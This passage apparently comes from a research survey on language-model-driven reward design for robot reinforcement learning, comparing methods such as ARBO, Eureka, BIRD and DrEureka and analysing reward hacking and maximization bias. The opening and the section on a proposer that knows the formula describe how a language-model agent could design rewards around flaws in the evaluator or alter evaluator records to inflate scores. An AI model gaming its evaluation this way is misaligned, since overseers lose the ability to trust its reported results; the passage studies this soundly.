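The agent can't fake a score, because it can't run the evaluator or change the record, but it can read the code that computes the task score, code that Eureka withheld from its model. The instructions tell the agent not to copy the evaluator mechanically, but nothing stops it from designing a reward around a flaw it finds in the evaluator.

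Li and colleagues tested ARBO against five baselines on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Every method used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and each search had 128 candidates. One of the baselines, ShinkaEvolve, is a general system for evolving programs. The table gives success rates for all ten tasks together and for three of them.

| Method | Mean of ten tasks | Grasp and place | Stack blocks | Catch, hands side by side |
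|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 0.330 | 0.917 | 0.541 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.560 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.323 | 0.372 |
| R* | 0.640 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.000 |

ARBO had the best score on seven tasks, and after 64 candidates it had already passed every baseline's final score. Grasping and stacking account for almost 60% of its lead over Eureka. Each figure is the best result among up to 128 training runs with a single random seed, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated searches. R* slightly beat ARBO on two tasks. Its low average is also weak evidence against the method, because its creators released no code and Li and colleagues had to rebuild it from the paper.

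ARBO and Eureka had equal numbers of candidates, but ARBO's agent read about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka's model. The extra language model use may be worthwhile, since training one policy took between 23 minutes and more than two hours.

ARBO's advantage over the baselines varied by field. On four walking tasks with 72 candidates, ARBO led early, but the baselines closed most of the gap. All the methods controlled traffic lights about equally well. The gap was widest on a simulated power grid, where agents trained with most of the baselines' best rewards never completed a full four-week scenario.

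Li and colleagues tested seven weakened versions of ARBO on one task from each field to find out which parts mattered. On average, these versions lost 29.6% of ARBO's gain: 6.0% on traffic lights, 19.3% on walking, 35.3% on manipulation and 57.7% on the power grid. On every task, removing the record of past trials hurt more than removing the agent's notes. A search tool that picked out relevant records for the agent was usually better than no record but worse than free access to the record. An ordinary coding agent without ARBO's framework did as well as ARBO on traffic lights but lost most of the gain on the power grid. The manipulation figure may be higher than it would be for a typical task, because it comes from grasp and place, where ARBO had its largest lead.

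ARBO also needs a capable model. With one that doesn't reason before answering, it gained almost nothing.

### An agent tunes a quadruped

ARBO's agent can change only the reward, whereas the agent in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* had much more freedom. A person set broad goals, and Claude, working through a coding tool, ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated quadruped that had to follow speed commands over rough ground. Claude edited the reward and the terrain, started training runs and stopped the ones that hung.

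Some of the agent's most useful work was outside weight tuning. When the simulator kept freezing, the agent ruled out several other causes and traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. It also copied four reward terms from public code, including one for moving diagonal legs together.

It then varied the weights mostly one at a time and combined the changes that helped. Early on, a run with weights of −10 on both body height and tilt collapsed immediately. Later, the best runs used the same two weights with different values for other terms, so a search that had ruled out −10 after the first failure would have missed them.

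The robot's tracking improved a great deal over the project, but smoother terrain is also easier to walk on, so the reward can't account for all of the improvement. The final changes reduced the velocity error only slightly, from 0.271 to 0.266 and then 0.263. According to the report, the best result was reproduced five times on different graphics cards. The repeats match to three decimal places, which suggests that they shared a random seed. If so, they don't show whether the drop from 0.271 to 0.263 was more than chance.

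### BIRD: the same budget for everyone

In each comparison so far, a team tested its own system against others. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published a broader comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Their benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods as different settings of one program, so that accidental differences in code don't affect the results.

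One comparison covered six of the methods (Eureka, REvolve, R*, RF-Agent, CARD and RDA) on 21 tasks, from pressing buttons to humanoid walking. CARD writes one reward per round and tests it on recorded attempts before training. RDA replaces the task score with a vision model's rating. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except for CARD, which trained four.

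REvolve did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect given that it had a tenth of the budget.

The researchers then took 30 individual design choices and added them one by one to Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied. Only four clearly helped:

- **Choosing the checkpoint:** evaluate the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward.
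- **Summarising:** give the language model a summary of the results.
- **Ranking by success:** use task success to compare candidates.
- **Short history:** show the model the last four exchanges.

With 30 tests at the usual 95% level, about one useless choice would appear to help by chance, so even this short list may be too long. The choices without a clear benefit are more surprising. Separate feedback on each reward term helped Eureka in Ma and colleagues' tests but made no clear difference in BIRD. Islands didn't clearly help either, although they are REvolve's main feature and REvolve ranked first. REvolve's advantage may come from something else, or islands may help only in combination with its other parts.

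### Later rounds mostly change the numbers

All the methods gained less from each additional round. The BIRD paper suggests this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients rather than the structure.

To look for further evidence, they measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward. This distance ignores differences in shaping that would not change the best policy. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the Meta-World tabletop tasks, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 from the reference, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92. The distance rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds for each of the four methods measured. A smaller distance also did not predict a higher score.

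This is consistent with small edits but doesn't prove that the edits were small, because a reward can change a lot while staying equally far from the reference. If this explanation is right, the language model uses much of its budget on a job that Bayesian optimisation can already do, and that R* does without training a policy each time. Neither the Eureka paper nor BIRD tests this by giving a numerical optimiser the same number of training runs.

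The researchers also searched over search methods. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA, such as writing a design plan before the code and keeping the current best reward until another beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the vision model's rating. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and this order held when the researchers left out the tasks they had used in development.

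It isn't clear which of the five choices mattered. The last step of the search added the checkpoint rule, turned off early stopping and increased the number of policies to 40 all at once, and the gain over RDA rose from 0.01 to 0.21.

### Why the two rankings disagree

REvolve ranks first among the published methods in BIRD's comparison but well below Eureka in Li and colleagues' table. The two studies differ in almost every setting.

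| | Li and colleagues | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka and REvolve | Eureka ahead, 0.792 to 0.655 | REvolve ahead |
| Language model | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Tasks | Ten, all two-handed | 21, of four kinds |
| Candidates per search | 128 | 40 |
| Rounds for Eureka | 32 rounds of 4 | 5 rounds of 8 |
| REvolve's population | Up to 13 rewards | Three islands |
| Searches per task | No repeats reported | 5 or 10 |

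The number of searches is probably the most important difference. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured two sources of luck separately on a small grid-world task. The standard deviation of success was 47.5 percentage points across the rewards the language model wrote and 0.3 points across training seeds. A search that tries 128 rewards will vary less than a single attempt, but comparing methods on one search each can still mislead. REvolve beat Eureka on three of Li and colleagues' ten tasks, and more than half of Eureka's overall lead comes from two tasks, closing a door and an underarm catch.

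The language model may matter too. In Gao and colleagues' results without the drawer, REvolve scores slightly higher than Eureka with GPT-4o-mini (0.88 to 0.83) and slightly lower with GPT-4o (1.11 to 1.19). Eureka could also benefit from the 32 rounds in Li and colleagues' study. It always continues from its latest batch, so a bad round wastes a fifth of its search in BIRD but only 3% with 32 rounds.

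BIRD's ranking is stronger general evidence because it rests on repeated searches and more varied tasks. Li and colleagues' table is more relevant to difficult two-handed manipulation with a large budget, and ARBO's lead in that table is large enough that luck alone is unlikely to explain it. Neither study compares ARBO with the ERA methods.

### When the written reward fails

Wang and colleagues also examined flaws in the generated rewards. In their main task, an agent in a grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. They call this reward flooding. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment's code, for example mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

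They tried to repair such rewards by training briefly, checking for warning signs and asking the language model for a revision. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, they warned the model about possible reward hacking. The table shows success rates after full training for different kinds of feedback, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards.

| Feedback to the language model | Key and door | Key in a corridor |
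|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a general list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a diagnosis of this reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement came from the general list, and the extra gain from a specific diagnosis may have been due to chance. In a stricter test on three language models, Wang and colleagues also included the list and a full description of the environment in the first prompt. After correction for multiple tests, none of the six comparisons showed a significant benefit from revising the reward. Writing several rewards and picking the best did about as well as revision.

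The warnings could also do harm. In a small test on the corridor task, switching off the reward-hacking check raised success from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had been prompting revisions to rewards that were working. The check makes even less sense for a running robot, since running has no point of success. In the key-and-door task, it can catch an agent that walks in circles to earn reward without raising its success rate.

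## How a weight search can game the score it is given

An outer loop removes some gaming and lets other gaming through. It helps to separate four situations:

- A policy exploits a reward term but does badly on the task. Its task score falls, so the search drops the reward.
- The unwanted behaviour raises the task score itself, so the search keeps the reward.
- A reward wins because of a lucky training run, or because it happens to suit one algorithm or simulator.
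- The proposer knows the formula for the task score and can aim at its weaknesses directly, instead of finding them by trial.

### Gaming that the search removes

The study of 30 experts by Booth and colleagues suggests how much an outer loop could help. Each expert had an hour to design a reward for the hungry-and-thirsty grid. The researchers then computed the best policy for each reward and checked whether that policy fed the agent as well as possible. 25 of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

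One expert gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With these values, the agent earns more by going to the food if it is close, but if it is far away, the agent earns more by staying hungry and never getting thirsty.

An outer loop can detect this kind of gaming only under the conditions it tests. If training reliably found the best policy for each reward, a search that tested opposite corners would have marked down all 16 flawed rewards, while one that tested only adjacent corners would have missed 11 of them.

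In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched over 12 numbers that set how much reward an agent in a grid world receives for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing a door. On a task with a key and a locked door, agents trained on the winning reward had an average success rate of 83% over the course of training. Metoyer then added an action that gave the same reward without any of those events, and the average fell to 14%. The search would have rejected this reward if the action had existed during the search.

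### When the task score favours the wrong behaviour

Suppose a designer wants a legged robot to go far without overloading its motors. The reward is forward speed minus a torque penalty, and the task score is the distance covered in a fixed time. The search tries three weights for the penalty, with these (invented) results in simulation:

| Torque weight | Distance | Peak torque, as a share of the motor limit |
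|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 m | 140% |
| 0.1 | 21 m | 90% |
| 0.5 | 15 m | 60% |

Each policy behaves as its reward specifies, without exploiting a loophole. With a weight of zero, the reward doesn't penalize torque, so the policy uses as much as helps it go faster. With a weight of 0.5, the policy moves more slowly to use less torque. The search picks the weight of zero because 24 is the largest number in the distance column, and this removes the penalty that the designer included to protect the motors.

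The simulated robot can reach 140% of the motor's torque limit only because this simulator doesn't enforce that limit. A real motor can't supply that much torque, so the real robot would probably stumble, even though the penalty may look unnecessary in simulation.

Now suppose the designer tells the search to reject any policy that exceeds the limit. The weight of 0.1 then wins, with 21 metres, even though the three policies haven't changed.

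If the search continues, it will try weights between 0 and 0.1. Assuming that distance and torque both change linearly over that range, a weight of 0.08 gives 21.6 metres at exactly 100% of the limit. The search therefore settles at the edge of what the designer allowed, which leaves no margin for a heavy load or a worn motor. Under the same assumption, a limit of 85% would leave some margin but reduce the distance by another 1.6 metres. Both limits apply only to peak torque, so a gait that runs every motor just below the limit continuously would pass, even if it overheated them.

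The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the task score for every percentage point above the limit. At 0.05 metres per point, the first policy still wins, 22 metres to 21. At 0.1 metres per point, it loses, 20 to 21. The winner changes at 0.075, so the designer is again choosing a weight by hand, this time inside the task score. A fixed limit avoids this problem when the manufacturer has already published one.

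A limit in the outer loop can only reject policies after training. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) studies constraints applied during training as a more direct way to specify required behaviour. With such a constraint, the policy learns to stay below the limit, so even a reward with no torque penalty could produce an acceptable gait.

### Winning by luck

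Suppose a search tries 80 candidates that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 0.70. Each gets one training run, and chance moves the measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured success rate will average about 0.82, which is 0.12 above its true rate. A candidate picked at random would do just as well.

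*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this maximization bias. If Gₕ is the measured average score of candidate h, then

E[maxₕ Gₕ] ≥ maxₕ E[Gₕ]

The left side is the expected score that a search reports, and the right side is the true score of the best candidate. Adding more candidates can therefore raise the reported score even if none of them is better than the existing ones.

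Candidates usually differ in their true scores, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores and the noise in a single training run both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner appears about 0.17 better than the average candidate, and half of that lead is real. Averaging three training runs per candidate, as Dierkes and colleagues did, would raise the real share to three quarters.

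Training new policies on the winning reward, as Ma and colleagues did for Eureka, corrects the reported number. In the first example, the new average would be close to 0.70, because the search did not use these runs to choose the winner. But the search may still have missed a better candidate that scored poorly by chance.

Repeating the training runs averages out luck, but it can't correct a flawed task score. If the designer trains the reward with no torque penalty ten more times, the robot will cover about 24 metres each time, at about 140% of the motor limit, and none of the scores will reflect this excess because the task score doesn't include torque.

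A few new runs can also miss a rare failure. In one case in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of training runs turned out very badly, so ten runs would miss the problem about 60% of the time. Five runs, as in Eureka's case, would miss it 77% of the time.

In Metoyer's search, CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 rewards, with three random seeds on each of two tasks. He then retrained the three best rewards from each method on ten new seeds per task. The average score of the CMA-ES rewards fell from 0.69 to 0.56, while that of the random-search rewards rose from 0.57 to 0.63, which reversed the ranking of the two methods. Luck in the search should have made both averages fall on retraining, so something else, such as a difference in how hard the seeds were, probably contributed.

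Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found much larger gaps when they tuned learning settings instead of rewards. One of their tasks was Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The table shows how many steps this took, so lower is better. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs.

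| Seeds per candidate | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

The settings that DEHB chose looked excellent on the tuning seeds but were more than four times worse on new ones. Lucky tuning seeds can't be the whole explanation, because using more seeds per candidate narrowed the gap for random search, while DEHB's results on new seeds got worse. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. They recommend keeping the tuning and test seeds separate and reporting both.

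Tuning usually does less damage than this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which covers machine learning more broadly, found that the effect was usually mild, but that in about 10% of cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried.

Searches that use language models also depend on picking the best of many attempts. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that its average generated reward was worse than the original hand-written one, while the best from several runs was often better. Because the candidates vary this much, a large part of the best one's advantage may well be real, but measuring how much requires new training runs.

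### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also win on every seed because it suits the learning algorithm used in the search. Booth and colleagues tested this with 5,196 rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid. Each of the four numbers in a reward could take one of nine values, and the researchers left out rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water.

For each reward, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. Training lasted 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each. They ranked the rewards by the total number of steps on which the agents were fed, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

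| Change | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

A2C and DDQN are two other algorithms that train neural networks. The experts wrote the 107 rewards in the last three rows during the study. A correlation of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount of 0.99 has only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8.

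These correlations look worse than they are for two reasons. Many of the rewards probably perform about equally well, so their order is random. The discount also changes how far ahead the agent looks, and therefore which policy is best for a given reward, so those three rows don't measure only fit to an algorithm.

But chance doesn't explain everything. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for one setting with the three best for another, using 1,000 new runs each. The difference was significant in 16 of 18 comparisons. One reward kept the agent fed for an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

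The largest difference between algorithms shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment. With one reward, the agent was fed for 232,055 of a possible million steps when trained with DDQN, but for only 107 when trained with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large gap. The researchers had picked the largest gap among many, so their own comparison was subject to maximization bias.

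The experts overfitted too. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted an expert's final reward as overfitted if one of that expert's earlier rewards beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 experts (68%) had overfitted. One had discarded a reward that gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031.

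The 68% figure is probably too high. The experts tried 4.1 rewards on average, so each final reward could lose in any of about nine comparisons, and the threshold was only 2% of the maximum. The study also covers only one small grid. Even so, the study makes it more likely that the different weights Faust and colleagues found under PPO and SAC reflect a real difference between the algorithms. To test for this, a designer would have to train a new policy on the winning reward with a second algorithm.

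### A proposer that knows the formula

A blind weight search has to try a torque weight of zero before it can discover that removing the penalty raises the score, but a language model told that the score is distance can leave the penalty out on its first attempt.

Eureka's model isn't given the scoring formula, but Li and colleagues let ARBO's agent read it. In their prompts for RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues include the success rates of earlier rewards and ask for a new reward with "a higher task score".

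*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains both the policies and the small language model that writes their rewards. The language model's own reward is the performance of the resulting policies on validation tasks. Whatever raises this validation score becomes more common in later proposals, including anything that exploits a flaw in the score. The system limits this to some extent by letting the model combine only ready-made building blocks.

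A language model that has the score's formula when it writes a reward isn't necessarily gaming the score. Human designers have the formula too, and if the score is sound, the designer wants the reward to aim straight at it. A language model also has some knowledge of robotics and may well include a torque penalty without being asked. But if the task score measures only distance, the search will favour candidates without the penalty.

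More generally, a proposer that could alter the evaluator or its records could raise the score without improving any policy.

### Does more search mean more gaming?

The general argument against automated reward search has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The search selects rewards by the task score F.
2. F leaves out things that people care about.
3. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that raises F at the expense of what F leaves out.
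4. So a larger search is more likely to return a reward that games F.

The search is designed to select policies by F, but the policies never train on F, as Chang and colleagues note for R²E. This limits how strongly the search can optimise F, because choosing the best of 80 policies is a much weaker form of optimisation than millions of training steps. A single choice can still have a large effect, since dropping the torque penalty lets all of those training steps go towards speed. The designer can prevent this by narrowing the search, for example by requiring a torque weight between 0.1 and 0.5, so that no candidate can remove the penalty.

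It is hard to think of a real task for which F, the score given to the search, leaves nothing out. Knox and colleagues say a full measure of driving would have to include progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. If F omits one of these, a change in that factor alone does not affect the score.

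A score can sometimes leave out part of what the owner values without causing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic and bedroom, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. An omission is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that counts.

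Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ improves one measure and worsens the other. In the torque example, the 24-metre policy scores higher on distance, but the designer prefers the 21-metre one. If the search had tried only the weights 0.1 and 0.5, the ranking by distance would have matched the designer's, and the same task score would have been safe to use.

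Their main theorem says that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a sum over states and actions of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so the return is linear in these frequencies. If neither condition holds, the two returns increase in different directions, and some small change in the frequencies will raise one and lower the other. The same result holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

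For a finite list of policies, the theorem guarantees that some reward differs from the true one without ever reversing its order, because there are gaps between the policies. An outer loop compares a finite list of trained policies, while the inner loop adjusts a policy continuously. An imperfect task score can therefore be safe for ranking 80 policies even though it would be unsafe to train on. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer has found such a score, and every new candidate adds a policy that the score might rank wrongly.

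These theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues also say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal of any size, even between policies that training would never reach, so a hackable score may never cause problems in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what a roboticist would ask. It starts from a reference policy and a substitute reward that correlates with the true one. The substitute is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. In a weight search, the reference could be the policy the team already had from hand tuning. If that was the 21-metre gait, a search that returns the 24-metre gait has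 given the team a worse policy.

Whether searching more candidates does harm depends on how the errors in the score F are distributed. If F equals a policy's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, a larger search finds winners with larger errors but also higher true values, so on average it still helps.

Exploits may instead be rare and have a large effect on the score. Suppose that one candidate in 200 produces a behaviour that scores higher on F than any policy that does the task as intended. The table compares the chance of trying at least one such candidate with the effect of luck from the earlier example.

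| Candidates tried | Expected luck in the winner's score | Chance of trying an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 80 | 0.12 | 33% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 99% |

As a search tries more candidates, the contribution of luck to the best score grows slowly, and new training runs remove it from the reported score. The chance of finding an exploit rises from negligible to almost certain, and the exploit would score high again in new runs. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and a real search doesn't draw its candidates independently. If it mostly makes small changes to one good reward, it tries fewer different ideas than the number of candidates suggests. But if one of those changes works as an exploit, the search will build on it.

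Some evidence for the premise comes from related problems. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on hand-made substitute rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases in which the true reward first rose along with the substitute and then suddenly collapsed, so a designer who stopped early would have seen only improvement. They cite another result showing that, under certain economic assumptions, optimising a substitute that ignores some of the features that matter can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad.

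For ordinary tuning, *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overfitting may appear only after the search has tried many settings, and that it also depends on the search method and the amount of data. All of this evidence is indirect because it comes from training on flawed rewards or tuning other settings. A direct test would run the same reward search with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and measure a quantity such as torque or falls each time.

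### The same flaw in hand tuning

None of this is specific to automation. People who tune by hand also keep the reward that gives the best result, and their idea of the best result leaves things out too. Running only a few trials doesn't make the process safe. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four rewards each, and most still submitted one that was wrong for some layouts of the grid. An outer loop with a sound task score would have done better on that kind of mistake.

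Running more trials still raises the chance of finding an exploit of the score. In the example above, someone who tries four rewards has a 2% chance of finding one, compared with 87% for a search that tries 400. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A person tuning by hand limits the optimisation unintentionally, because they get tired or run out of time.

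The other difference is that a person tuning by hand usually watches the trained robot. This is easy with four policies, but few people would watch 400. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that watching also has drawbacks, because each check requires a trained policy and the designer can end up fitting the reward to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment.

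A designer watching video would notice a humanoid that rolls along the ground, but might not notice the motors running at 140% of their limit, because video doesn't show torque and the 24-metre gait might look excellent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* likewise found that people judged success poorly from video when success depended on contact force. The designer would also need a plot of the torques.

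Someone tuning by hand who saw that plot could decide that torque matters and change what counts as a good result, whereas an automated search would keep ranking policies by distance until its budget ran out.

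## High-scoring rewards on real robots and under human judgement

When Faust and colleagues watched videos of their winning policies, they saw movements that were not apparent from the scores. The clearest example is Humanoid Standup, in which a simulated humanoid has to get up off the ground. The policy that won when the task score was the standard return jumped up, fell down and got up again in a loop. The one that won on height rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. The main text calls the task only "Humanoid", which is also the name of their walking task, but they used height as a score only for Standup, and their appendix describes the same loop under Standup.

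The loop came from the only policy in the videos that stood up fully, although it looks worse. In the search that used height, few agents reached the standing height of about 1.4 metres. Many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee.

Neither score measures whether the humanoid gets up and stays up. The standard reward counts height at every step, so a humanoid that spends half its time at 1.4 metres and half on the ground at 0.1 metres earns as much for height as one that stays at 0.75 metres throughout. A stricter score, such as 1 for reaching 1.4 metres and 0 otherwise, would give the crouching humanoid 0. Faust and colleagues decided against such a score because it would give the search no way to distinguish a humanoid that sits up from one that never moves.

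In the search that used the standard return, the winning weight on height was about equal to the weight on the impact penalty. Surprisingly, in the search that used height, the winning weight on height was only a quarter of the weight on the impact penalty. The heavier impact penalty may explain the steadier movement, though one winner from each search isn't enough to establish this.

A high-scoring robot can look wrong because the score leaves out something the designer cares about, as it does here. It can also look wrong if the simulator allows a movement that would fail on a real robot, or if the viewer dislikes the style of a robot that does its job safely. A better task score would fix the omission but not the simulator error, and a difference in taste may not need fixing.

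### DrEureka: safety in the instructions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted Eureka for real robots in *DrEureka*. Eureka scores every policy in simulation. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often score higher there by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search comes to favour rewards without safety terms such as a torque penalty. The same problem occurred in the invented torque example, where the search picked a torque weight of zero.

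DrEureka puts the safety requirements into GPT-4's instructions and leaves GPT-4 to balance them against the task. The paper also considers adding safety terms to the winning reward afterwards, but someone would have to write those terms by hand, and a term that is too large can make the robot so cautious that it barely does the task.

The main test was to make the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The safety instructions were to keep the torso steady and level at a height of about 0.34 metres, move the legs smoothly, make only small changes from one action to the next, and keep the joints within their limits. GPT-4 then wrote and revised rewards in the usual Eureka loop.

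The task score contained none of this. At each step it was

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the forward speed. The instructions therefore influence which rewards GPT-4 proposes but not which ones the search keeps. They narrow the search, much as a fixed range for the torque weight would. GPT-4 could still write weak safety terms, and the search would favour them if they helped the robot hold its speed.

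The winning reward multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · L · exp(−0.1d)

Here h is the height of the torso, g measures its tilt, and d is the size of the change in action. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. In a weighted sum, a robot can make up for bad posture by running at the right speed. With this reward, a robot with a joint past its limit gets nothing on that step, whatever its speed, and one whose torso is 20 centimetres too low gets only 37% of the reward it would otherwise get.

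The reward has no torque term, which is odd given the reason for the safety instructions. The human-written reward for the same robot, a weighted sum of 12 terms, does penalise torque.

### A fast gait that failed on the real robot

To test the safety instructions, Ma and colleagues also ran the search without them. The winning reward from that search had only three terms, for speed, smooth actions and little body rotation. They trained both policies in the comparison without domain randomization.

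| Instructions | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only (plain Eureka) | 1.83 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

In simulation, the plain Eureka policy ran with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground, and on the real robot it fell on its face at the starting line. But it came closer to the target speed in simulation than the policy it was compared with, running at 1.83 metres per second rather than 1.70. At a constant speed, these would score 0.89 and 0.70 per step, so a search choosing between the two by task score would pick the plain Eureka policy.

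This comparison comes closest of all the DrEureka results to isolating the effect of the reward, because both policies used the same robot and neither was trained with randomized physics. But it compares only one winning reward from each version of the instructions. The safety instructions also described an ordinary gait, including torso height, so the improvement may come more from that description than from the general request for safe behaviour.

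The failure came mainly from a gap between the simulator and the real world. If the researchers had computed the same score on the real track, the fallen robot would have scored almost zero and the search would have rejected the reward used to train it. The score was a reasonable measure of running, but the simulator gave the wrong value for this gait. The posture terms probably helped by steering the policy towards gaits that depend less on the simulator's errors. A person watching the simulated robot drag its hip would probably have rejected the gait too.

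A year earlier, Ma and colleagues had been more optimistic about transfer, writing in the Eureka paper that strong results in Isaac Gym boded well for real robots. They mention a preliminary experiment in which a real robot hopped using a Eureka reward, but their discussion of it includes no speeds or success rates. The Go1 result shows that a good score in simulation is not enough to ensure that a reward works on a real robot.

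### Choosing the physics

Even with a sensible reward, the policy still depends on one setting of the simulator's physics. Domain randomization reduces this dependence, but someone has to decide which properties to vary and by how much. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may fail on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may never learn the task.

Ma and colleagues found the outer limits by testing the policy they already had:

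1. Take the policy trained on the winning reward, without randomization.
2. Change one physical property, such as friction, and leave the rest at their defaults.
3. Run the policy in the altered simulator and check whether it still succeeds.
4. Repeat over a wide range of values, and record the lowest and highest at which it succeeds.

This takes little computing because it involves no training. They call the result a reward-aware physics prior, since the limits depend on the reward that produced the policy. They then gave GPT-4 the limits and asked it to choose which properties to randomize and over what ranges. It wrote 16 configurations, and the table shows part of one.

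| Property | Values tested | Range in which the policy succeeded | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in the centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 is normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Speed of random pushes (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
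| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

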